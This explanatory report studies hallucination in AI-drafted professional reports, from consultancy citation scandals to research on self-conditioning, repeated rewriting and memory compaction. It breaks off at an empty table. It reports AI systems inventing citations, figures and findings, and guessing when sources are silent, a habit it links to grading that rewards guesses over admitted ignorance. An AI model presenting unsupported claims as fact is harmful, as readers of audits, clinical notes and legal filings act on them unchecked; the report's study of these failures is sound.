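# Hallucination in AI-written professional reports: how it is detected, and whether filtering stored memory stops errors from accumulating

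## Reports, source records and stored notes

A language model hallucinates when it presents something as fact that its source material does not support. Hallucination is most serious in professional reports such as audits, clinical summaries, legal analyses and security investigations, because readers act on them without checking the source files. Language models now draft all of these, often over many rounds in which they reread their earlier notes. A mistake in a note can therefore reappear in every later round. One proposed remedy is self-filtering memory, in which a model screens the notes it stores or keeps.

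### The consultancy cases

The best-documented public failures come from consulting firms. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page report on its shortage of doctors and nurses, for which it had paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million. In November the *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited academic papers that do not exist, including in its cost-effectiveness analyses. Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that one of the supposed authors, Gail Tomblin Murphy of Dalhousie University, had worked with only three of the six colleagues listed beside her. Deloitte Canada replied that it stood by its recommendations and was correcting a small number of citations. It said that AI had not written the report and that staff had used it "selectively" to support some references.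 In October, news had broken that Deloitte's Australian firm would partly refund a $290,000 government report in which a researcher had found nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on customer service and "agentic AI" (AI systems that carry out tasks rather than only answering questions), which it had published in October 2025. The evidence against the report came from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and faulty citations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covers all 45 of the report's citations: five accurately identify a real source, 28 get details of a real source wrong, and 12 are too vague to trace. GPTZero then compared the 33 traceable sources with the case studies that cited them, and rated 12 as supporting the text, seven as supporting part of it and 14 as not supporting it.

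The accuracy of a citation did not show whether its source supported the text. KPMG's footnote about the bank UBS gives the correct title of a real article, but the article does not describe AI agents. The footnote about the energy company Intellihub has the wrong title and date, but its source does support the case study. Software that only looked up titles would have passed the UBS footnote and failed the Intellihub one.

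UBS, Transport for London, the Swiss railways and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) all disputed a KPMG report's account of how they use AI when the *Financial Times* asked them, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). KPMG had written, for instance, that the NHS in Greater Manchester used AI agents to triage patients and predict readmissions. The footnote led to an announcement about a lung cancer tool, according to Futurism's *Insulting Firm*. KPMG took the report down and opened an investigation. It is unconfirmed which AI system its staff used and for how much of the work, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

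In July the same series, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, examined four reports from PwC Middle East. One stated that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using "Citizen Pulse", a PwC framework for analysing feedback from citizens. None of the cited pages supports this, and GPTZero found little sign that the framework exists outside the report, although PwC's Australian firm had run surveys under that name. Another report stated that China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars. The International Energy Agency publication it cites gives 3.58 million, and GPTZero traced the 13 million to a count of cars sold. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* verified the errors. PwC replied that it has "quality control processes for research and content development"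 and expects its people to follow them. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* found no explanation in that reply.

In November 2026 GPTZero flagged 15 of the 89 citations in a farm policy paper by Accenture's African arm and IE University. It flagged 16 more in two research papers by Accenture staff that were not official company publications. The farm paper said AI had detected a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1% accuracy, but the study it cited was, according to GPTZero, about cocoa in Africa. Accenture said its review of the farm paper had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations. It promised a corrected version but would not explain how it had reached those findings. Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) notes that GPTZero also flags real publications cited with a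 wrong title, author or date, so the 31 may include real studies, despite the headline.

These findings are stronger evidence that the reports contain errors than that AI caused them. GPTZero has a commercial interest in them, and its write-ups of KPMG and PwC both end by inviting readers to try its citation checker. According to Fortune (2026), the tool searches the web and academic databases for each cited work. The company says that it catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but concedes that it produces more false alarms than missed errors because it flags anything it cannot verify online. Still, anyone can open a cited page and see whether it mentions AI agents, and in the KPMG case the organisations themselves confirmed that the text was wrong. The evidence that AI caused the errors consists mostly of the style of the mistakes and the scores from GPTZero's own AI-text detector. However,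 Deloitte admitted some use of AI, and one link in a PwC footnote still carried a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT.

The errors also spread. KPMG's report said that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, while a KPMG survey from the same month gives 71% for what looks like the same question. Trade publications repeated the 55% figure, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT and Gemini cited the report in their answers. Something similar happens within a single long report when a model works from its own earlier notes.

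### How a model produces a long report

A language model writes by continuing the text in front of it, and there is a limit to how much text it can have in front of it at once. This limit is its context window. Suppose the window holds a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 750,000 words of English, and suppose the file for an audit runs to 20,000 pages of 400 words each. The file then holds 8 million words, and the model needs at least eleven passes to read it. In practice it needs more, since its instructions and earlier notes take up room as well. The work goes roughly like this:

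1. The model reads a first batch of documents.
2. It writes notes on the batch: figures, dates, open questions, perhaps a pointer to the page where each fact stands. The batch then leaves the context window.
3. It reads the next batch together with some or all of the notes so far, and adds to the notes or changes them.
4. Once it has read every batch, it rereads the notes and drafts the report, mainly from the notes and only here and there from an original document that it opens again.
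5. It revises the draft, often several times, rereading draft and notes on each round.

A larger context window means fewer passes, but notes would still be needed. A long investigation can take many sessions, and in ordinary use a model's parameters do not change between them. A new session therefore starts with nothing from earlier ones unless the surrounding software supplies some text. Often the work is also split among several models, so the model drafting the conclusions was never given the documents that another model summarised.

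*Stored memory* here means any text that a model writes in one step and that it, or another model, reads in a later step. It includes notes, running summaries, lists of findings and earlier drafts. In the imagined audit, 2,000 words of notes on each of eleven batches would come to 22,000 words, or about one word for every 360 in the file. Notes that short have to leave out almost everything, so it matters whether they keep the right material and preserve its meaning.

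### What counts as an error

The *source record* is the set of documents, data and logs that a report should be based on and that a reader can check it against. The record for one footnote in the KPMG report is the page it cites, while the record for an audit is the whole file. Stored memory is not part of the source record, even though a model may read its notes and the documents in the same context window. A note giving a revenue figure shows only that a model once wrote that figure down, so someone has to check the accounts to find out whether it is right.

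Checking a report requires splitting it into *claims*, single statements that a reader can judge true or false by themselves. For example, KPMG wrote that UBS uses AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance monitoring, on a platform developed jointly with Microsoft. UBS called this "factually incorrect", the International Accounting Bulletin reported, but that phrase doesn't identify which parts were wrong. KPMG's description contains at least four claims, and some could be true while others are false.

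In the rest of this report, a *hallucination* is a claim stated as established fact that the source record contradicts or does not support. Researchers disagree on what the word means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* how the earliest work on generated text used it for content unfaithful to a given source, and later work extended it to false claims about the world, failures to follow instructions and faulty logic. They argue for reserving it for confident errors, because expressed uncertainty gives the reader a reason to check. They found that only 35% of papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed from these papers, all but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four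 said their own work had done so.

The definition used here compares a claim with its source, as older definitions do, and borrows the condition about confidence. So "the company may have missed a payment" is not a hallucination if the file gives some reason to think so, even if the company paid on time.

A report with no unsupported claims can still have two other faults. A *redundant statement* is a claim that adds nothing to what the report or the stored memory already says. For example, the PwC report on Citizen Pulse prints the same paragraph on pages 4 and 10, which GPTZero attributes to human error. An *omission* is something important in the source record that the report or the stored memory leaves out.

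### Harrow Mills

An invented company, Harrow Mills, will serve as the running example. Its source record has four entries:

- audited revenue for 2024: £41.2m
- unaudited revenue for 2025: £38.6m
- an email saying that a bank covenant "might be breached" in the third quarter
- a supplier's claim against the company, settled on 12 March

From this record a model drafts four sentences:

- (A) Revenue fell 6.3% in 2025.
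- (B) The company breached its covenant in the third quarter.
- (C) Sales declined by roughly 6%.
- (D) The auditor qualified the accounts.

The arithmetic in A is right. The drop from £41.2m to £38.6m is £2.6m, which is 6.3% of £41.2m. But A omits the word "unaudited". Nobody outside the company has yet examined the 2025 figure, whereas the 2024 figure has been audited. If the audit added £1m to 2025 revenue, the fall would shrink to 3.9%. The record supports only the narrower claim that unaudited revenue for 2025 was 6.3% below the audited figure for 2024. On a strict reading, A is therefore a hallucination, though a mild one, and many checkers would pass it because both numbers are in the file. The word may well have been lost before drafting began. If the model's note said only "2025 revenue £38.6m", the model could not have told from the note that the figure was provisional.

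A covenant is a promise in a loan agreement, for example to keep debt below some multiple of earnings, and a breach can entitle the bank to demand its money back. The email mentions a breach only as a possibility, and nothing in the file shows that one happened. B is a hallucination because it presents the breach as fact.

B could still be true. If the bank holds a letter, never copied into the file, confirming that Harrow Mills broke the covenant in August, then B is true but unfaithful to the record, because the model had no grounds for it. A statement can also be faithful to the record but false. "Audited revenue for 2024 was £41.2m, and the company earned that much" would follow the accounts faithfully but be false if managers had booked sales that never took place and the auditor had missed them. Likewise, a journalist who accurately summarised KPMG's passage on UBS would have been faithful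 to KPMG but, on UBS's account, wrong about UBS. Comparing a report with its source record catches unfaithful statements, including any that happen to be true, but cannot catch errors already in the record.

C redundantly restates A, with "sales" for "revenue" and a rounder number, and it also omits "unaudited". A hurried reader may take it for a second finding that confirms the first. If an editor later corrects A but overlooks C, the report will be inconsistent.

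D is the clearest hallucination of the four sentences, because nothing in the record supports it. An auditor "qualifies" accounts by attaching a reservation to the formal opinion on them, which can alarm lenders. The record shows that the 2024 revenue was audited but does not mention the auditor's opinion. D still sounds ordinary, since auditors do qualify accounts and a report on a company in difficulty might well mention it.

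The draft omits the settlement with the supplier. The seriousness of this omission depends on the sum, which the record does not give, but a reader assessing the company's debts would want to know that the dispute existed and is over. Someone who only checked A, B, C and D against the file would not notice the omission. To find it, they would have to go through the file and check whether the draft uses each entry.

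## How unsupported statements enter a report

Sentence B in the Harrow Mills draft turned an email's "might be breached" into a breach. A model can make that mistake, and many others, in a single draft, before it has reread any notes. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) lists ten types of error in summaries of financial texts: entity swap, numerical error, negation flip, temporal confusion, causal fabrication, unsupported inference, detail fabrication, merging claims, omission of qualifiers and over-generalisation. The list does not name invented citations or accounts of documents that the model never received, though both occur in professional work.

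Some of these errors happen even though the record contains the right information. Research on training is more relevant to the errors that happen because that information is missing.

### When the record has the answer

Suppose a model receives the four Harrow Mills entries and writes one sentence at a time. The explanations given here for its errors are partly conjecture, because the wording of an error rarely shows its cause.

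Sentence B omits the qualifier "might", and sentence A omits "unaudited". Such words are easy to drop because a summary has to be shorter than its source, and the sentence reads just as smoothly without them.

A model can also merge two facts incorrectly to keep a sentence short. Here, the model combines the two revenue entries into one sentence: "Audited revenue was £41.2m in 2024 and £38.6m in 2025." The figures and years are right, but the sentence wrongly describes the 2025 figure as audited. This is worse than sentence A, which didn't say whether the 2025 figure was audited.

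In an entity swap, the model takes facts from the file but attributes them to the wrong party. For example, the file records a supplier's claim against Harrow Mills, but the model writes that Harrow Mills settled its claim against a supplier. A lender would then think the settlement brought in money, when it may have cost the company money. Swaps seem most likely where several parties of the same kind appear close together, as banks do in a loan agreement.

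A model can also alter a number. For example, it might read £38.6m but write £36.8m, which would change a 6.3% fall in revenue to 10.7%. Models produce a figure piece by piece, and the wrong figure fits the sentence as well as the right one. Models can make the same kind of error when recalling a figure from training. The answer to one finance question used by Pawar and colleagues was 15 December 2022, but the response gave 15 December 2021.

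A model can invent a causal link between two true statements. If a company's file shows that revenue fell and that the company had a dispute with a supplier, the model may write that revenue fell because of the dispute, even though nothing in the file connects them. Business writing usually explains a fall in revenue, so much of the text the model learned from would have given a reason at this point. A checker who looks up each half of the sentence will find both in the file and can miss that the link between them is unsupported.

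The same record can illustrate the other four types. A negation flip would change the supplier's claim to "not settled", and temporal confusion would move the settlement to the third quarter. Over-generalisation would turn one year's fall into "a long decline". An unsupported inference would be that the company is close to insolvency.

### When the record has no answer

The file does not include the amount Harrow Mills paid the supplier, so a model that writes "the company settled the claim for £350,000" has made up a plausible detail. AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes, make similar errors. In an outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations. The drafts included medicines, drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking habits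 that nobody had discussed. Clinic notes normally have a place for each of these, which may be why the software added them.

Citations have an even more regular form. A reference to an American court decision consists of two names, a volume, a series of law reports and a page, and a model can reproduce that pattern without referring to a real case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, collected examples from court filings. A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. An attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Another filing attributed a quotation to *Chambers v. NASCO* that does not appear in the decision. Yet another cited a real case for a point the case did not discuss, much like KPMG's footnote about UBS.

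The model may also be asked to describe a document whose text it never received. Suppose the instruction is "summarise the auditor's opinion in the attached letter", but the software failed to attach the letter or attached a scan with no readable text. The instruction implies that the letter is there, and such requests are usually followed by a summary, so the model may write one anyway. Sentence D, "The auditor qualified the accounts", could easily have come about this way.

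The closest experimental evidence concerns missing answers rather than missing documents. Pawar and colleagues gave models 30 sets of five questions about regulatory or financial documents, and the document never contained the answer to the fifth question. In one set, the fifth question asked for a company's revenue in 2003, but the document was its annual filing for 2023. The researchers instructed the models to write "Not provided in context" when the answer was missing. All 30 sets of answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, were labeled "hallucinated". The label covers a whole set, so some of the errors may be in answers to questions that the document did cover.

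### Why a model guesses

When a file does not state a sum, a model can say so without error, but models often make an unsupported statement instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this to how developers train and test models. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

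Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They compare writing with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that writes few errors must therefore also sort well, and where sorting is hard, writing will go wrong. In symbols,

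err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate at judging whether statements are valid when half of them are. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies, and pretraining tends to make it small. When both of these terms are small, a model that misjudges 10% of statements will be wrong in close to 20% of what it writes.

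Birthdays are hard to sort because they follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on facts of this kind is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The sum that Harrow Mills paid doesn't appear in the training text at all, so pretraining could not supply it.

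Developers then refine the model in *post-training*, and could in principle teach it to admit when information is missing. On this account, the way they grade the model discourages such admissions. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one could give partial credit. A report template would create the same incentive if its grader rewarded every completed field without penalising invented entries.

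One proposal is to state a penalty in the instructions, telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident because a mistake loses *t*/(1−*t*) points. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure would average half a point, so it should answer.

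This is more an argument about incentives than an experiment. It accounts well for the invented settlement sum, the invented case and the summary of a missing letter, because in each of them the honest answer is "not stated". It explains the £36.8m error less well, since copying the right figure would have scored higher than any guess. The same paper gives another possible cause for such errors, which is that the model may be poor at the task. When asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", even though the word was in the question. The model processes text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

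### Falsehoods that models learn from themselves

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, and training on that text can teach them false facts. A common form of post-training samples several attempts at a question and rewards those with the right final answer. The reward makes everything in those attempts more likely in future, including any false statements along the way. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) illustrates this with a model that suggests Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the suggestion and then answers the question correctly.

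The researchers tested six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two collections of questions: QuALITY, which covers articles and stories that the models first trained on, and TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge. Each model trained on 3,609 questions from each collection. GPT-4.1-mini extracted false statements from attempts that had earned a reward and turned each into a four-option multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one option. The researchers then compared how often the model chose the falsehood just before the reward with how often it did so, on average, at later stages of training. As a control, they did the same with falsehoods from questions the model never trained on.

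Models chose the rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often after the reward, versus 0.17 points for the comparison group. The rise averaged 5.66 points on QuALITY and 4.01 on TriviaQA, and it occurred in every model on both. Retracting a falsehood made almost no difference, as the rise for retracted and unretracted statements differed by no more than 0.18 points in any model. The effect was strongest for hard questions, perhaps because the training method gives extra weight to a correct attempt when most attempts fail. A standard penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the rise by only about half a point.

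Models were also tested on questions where "None of the above" replaced one of the options and was the correct choice. They chose it 7.23 points less often after training with the reward. On QuALITY, Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 41.59% to 23.95%. Training had made the models less likely to reject all the available answers, which is roughly what a drafter must do when the file doesn't contain the needed information.

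A rise of five points is modest for any single falsehood, but about 25% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained false facts. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that choosing an option in a quiz is different from writing it unprompted, but they found that the probability of generating the falsehoods also rose, which is closer to free writing. The quizzes tested what the models had memorised, with no source document to consult, so the results are better evidence of how a model fills a gap than of how it misreads a file.

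### How often it happens

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports the largest count in clinical work, by Asgari and colleagues. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from notes generated under 18 experimental set-ups. They found hallucinations, meaning clinically relevant inaccuracies with no basis in the original data, in 1.47% of the sentences, and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. They judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

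*Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* summarises two smaller studies that counted how many documents contained errors. In 2026 Grolleau and colleagues had physicians review 100 clinical summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two contained hallucinations and 25 had omissions. In 2025 Song and colleagues tested a model based on Llama 3 8B. In 50 notes, they found six omissions and one invention, a description of procedures that never took place.

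Some clinical figures are far higher. *CuraView* (2026) examined discharge summaries that Meditron-7B, a small medical model, had written for 25 hospital patients. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%), 38 of them for invented facts. The checker was also a language model, and no physician reviewed its results, so the 29% is a rough screening estimate.

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, released from late 2023 to late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 case citations against legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. The rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These are minimum figures, since a real case cited for something it never decided counts as correct. Newer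 models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which makes checking slower.

Legal research software can hallucinate even though it looks up documents before it answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which commercial products of this type hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker includes only cases that came to light, so it doesn't measure the share of AI-assisted filings that contain errors.

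An older, more alarming figure that still circulates comes from *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024), which reported that about 80% of machine-written legal analyses contained some hallucination. A language model judged 500 passages each from GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The definition of hallucination covered repetition, informal style and wrongly formatted citations as well as false claims about cases. The figure is of historical interest but is a poor guide to how often current models invent law.

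In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 bug reports for Mozilla software. The prompt told the model not to invent anything and to write "Not specified" where the report lacked a required section. Three of the researchers labelled the results and found fabricated content in 12.3% and missing information in 47.9%. These are percentages of summaries according to the abstract, but of summary segments according to the main text. The researchers capped the summaries at 90 or 180 tokens, which probably explains some of the missing information.

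### Why the rates do not compare

These studies don't show that doctors can trust AI drafts more than programmers can, partly because they count different things. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and errors occur independently, about 26% of 20-sentence notes will contain at least one. The same clinical study could therefore produce a hallucination rate of 1.47% by sentence or about 26% by note.

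The unit used to calculate a hallucination rate can reverse how models rank. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invent the names of software packages, which are ready-made components that programmers install. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest percentage of package names that were invented, at 5.02%, but the lowest percentage of responses that contained an invented name, at 2.15%. The order changed mainly because the model refused 31.51% of the prompts, and each refusal counted as a response without an invented package.

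Definitions of hallucination also differ. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that medical inference is not fabrication. If a patient describes chest pain when climbing stairs and the note records "possible angina", a strict checker would mark that as unsupported, while many doctors would call it competent note-taking. With such choices unsettled, published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed reporting checklist for such studies.

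The measured hallucination rate can depend more on the reference material than on the model. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, took 400 answers by four models to questions about Ukrainian law and looked up every cited statute in a database built from court decisions. When the database held about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the citations seemed to be hallucinated. Ten weeks later it held 331 million records, and the rate for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%. All 54 citations flagged using the smaller database named real provisions.

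Comparisons within a study are safer, because the unit, definition and checker stay the same. In all four studies above that counted both faults, models left out information more often than they invented it. The ratio was about two to one in the notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, four to one in the bug reports, six to one for Song and colleagues and twelve to one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

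## How errors accumulate when a model rereads its own text

Those error rates come from single drafts. A long audit takes many steps, and at each step the model can make another error and has more of its own text to reread.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability *p*, and no step affects any other. The probability that it gets all *n* steps right is then

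(1 − p)^n

If *p* is 1% and the work takes 100 steps, about 37% of runs (0.99^100) would be error-free. Cutting *p* to 0.1% would raise that share to about 90%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of making no errors falls to 50%. If p is the error rate per step, the number of steps is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p), which is 69 at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. A small improvement in accuracy on short tests can therefore mean that a model can handle much longer tasks.

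Counting only error-free runs is a strict measure for a report, because a wrong digit in a footnote counts as much as an invented covenant breach. The average number of errors, *n* × *p*, is a less strict measure. At an error rate of 1%, 100 steps produce one error on average.

The formula for clean runs assumes that the error rate is constant, the model never repairs a mistake and errors are independent. Errors are no longer independent when a model rereads its own text. If the error rate is 1% until the first mistake and 5% afterwards, because the model is now rereading a mistake, the chance of a clean run of 100 steps is still 37%, since a clean run contains no mistake to reread. But the average number of errors per run rises from 1 to about 2.5, and all the extra errors occur in runs that already contain a mistake.

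### Errors that lead to more errors

*Self-conditioning* is the tendency of a model to make more errors when the text it reads contains its own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues tested for it with a task that required little planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

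The main experiment tested seven open models, four from the Qwen3 family (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three from the Gemma3 family (4 to 27 billion). The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having answered every turn correctly fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1%, that would have taken 69 turns.

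The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as right if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A mistake in turn 5 therefore did not automatically make turn 6 wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the turns went on, perhaps because the text was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes.

To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones and set the share that were wrong. With a completely correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length caused some of the loss. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The length was the same in each case, so the mistakes must have caused the extra loss.

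Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Three very large ones (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. A likely reason is that models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of wrong answers most probably continues with another wrong answer. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from what they read, including patterns of errors.

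Thinking modes, which rely on extra training to reason at length before answering, removed the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its working did not remove the effect.

Leading models now generally think before they answer, so they may be less prone to self-conditioning than the small models in the main experiment. But the result may not carry over fully to reports. The researchers found that the thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. A model can ignore its earlier answers when the dictionary and all the words are still in its context window, but a model drafting a report from notes has only those notes to rely on once the source documents have left the window.

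Sinha and colleagues also tried remedies that needed no retraining, such as telling the model to check its previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks took up so much text that the models ran out of context sooner and then did worse. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

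Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. The shorter this window, the longer Gemma3 12B kept going, because the window contained fewer of its old mistakes. This method suits a running total, which depends only on the last total and the next number, better than an audit, where a conclusion may depend on a contract from the first batch.

There is some evidence of the same problem in more realistic work. The researchers examined annotated failures from three tests of AI agents. They estimated that the agent had kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). These figures are rough because it is often a matter of opinion which step was wrong.

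A single error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a long series of records and number each one. Without interference, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. In 20 new runs, Serval secretly added 10 to the number in the model's last answer around step 100. In every run, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it.

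In another 20 runs, a program that knew the true count put a reminder of it before each later message, and the model returned to the right number within two steps every time. It is unclear whether a single reminder would have been enough. Serval also found that a block of irrelevant text before each record made the model miscount in all 20 runs. Cluttered notes might cause similar errors in a figure that a model carries from one round to the next.

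### Repeated rewriting

In these experiments the old answers stayed unchanged, but a model that keeps notes often rewrites its notes. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied how rewriting affects facts by having models translate short English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. The texts came from news articles, book summaries and film scripts, and the main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. After each round, the researchers split the new English version into small factual statements and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original.

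One news item concerned a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated the item into Thai and back into English. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000 after a rock came loose from it. By the fiftieth, the fine had become compensation for the bus, and by the hundredth, the money was going to a small car after a collision and an explosion. The figure 50,000 remained throughout, but its currency and meaning had changed.

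Facts disappeared several times faster when text was translated through Thai than through French, probably because the models were trained on less Thai. Longer chains lost more facts. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, using both Llama and Mistral, only about 5% of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds.

A smaller test, which involved no translation, is more relevant to auditors' notes. The researchers told the models to repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles in English while keeping the full meaning. Factual accuracy fell more steadily than in translation and was still falling after 100 rounds. It fell fastest when three models took part, so systems that pass notes from one model to another may be at greater risk.

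The researchers reduced the loss but could not prevent it. They varied *temperature*, which controls how random each word choice is, while Llama translated text into French and back. With the temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, presumably because the model had settled on wording that it repeated each time. At the highest temperature, accuracy kept falling. Stricter instructions to preserve the meaning also helped. All the models had seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may lose facts more slowly.

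Rewriting notes usually means shortening them. Engineers call this *compaction*, and a model on a long job may do it many times as its context window fills up. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) reports a small experiment on compaction. A model read a long document in chunks, with twelve facts scattered through it. In one version, the model regularly replaced its working memory with a summary it had written. In the other, the software archived every chunk and fetched the relevant one when a question came.

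With the archive, the model recalled about 95% of the facts however often the text was compacted. When each summary overwrote the previous one, it recalled between 33% and 56%, and it did worst when it summarised most often. Once a summary left out a fact, no later summary could restore it. Because the archive kept the whole text, the experiment is better evidence for keeping the sources than for any particular way of taking notes.

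Colaco and Lahjouji also give a lower bound on error that applies to any compressed memory:

P_e ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log |Y|

Here P_e is the probability of a wrong answer. H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty in the answer, in bits, given the question but not the memory. B is the number of bits the memory can hold, and |Y| is the number of possible answers. The bound applies when B is smaller than the amount of information the question requires from the original text. Some answers must then be wrong, no matter how the memory compresses the text.

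This lower bound on the error rate is correct, but it is a weak guide to any particular report. Suppose a settlement could be any of 1,024 equally likely sums, which takes 10 bits to specify, and the memory holds only 4 bits. The bound is then (10 − 4 − 1)/10, or 50%. The actual error rate would be about 98%, because 4 bits only narrow the sum down to 64 possibilities and the model would have to guess among them. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether Harrow Mills breached its covenant, the bound is zero even if the memory holds nothing.

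The bound also covers only one compression. The two researchers predict that error will grow faster than linearly with the number of repeated summaries. Simple compounding would make it grow more slowly than linearly. If each summary kept every remaining fact with a probability of 90%, the loss would be 10% after one summary, 19% after two and 27% after three. Faster growth would require later summaries to do more damage than earlier ones.

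The experiment does not establish that, because the error rate varied only between 44% and 67%, and the paper describes the loss as roughly half the facts at every frequency. The test also used a single model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is very small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much a leading model would lose.

### Where memory systems go wrong

Several companies and research groups offer *memory systems*, software that picks facts out of a conversation, stores them as short entries and supplies the relevant ones later. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, tested six, counting two versions of Mem0 separately. They invented 20 users with jobs, illnesses, friends and changing tastes, and wrote long conversations between each user and an assistant. They checked each system at three points: when it extracted facts, when it updated entries, and when GPT-4o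 used the entries to answer questions. GPT-4o also graded the results.

The table gives the results for conversations of about 160,000 tokens per user, in per cent.

| System | Facts extracted | Accuracy of stored entries | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly | Answers hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
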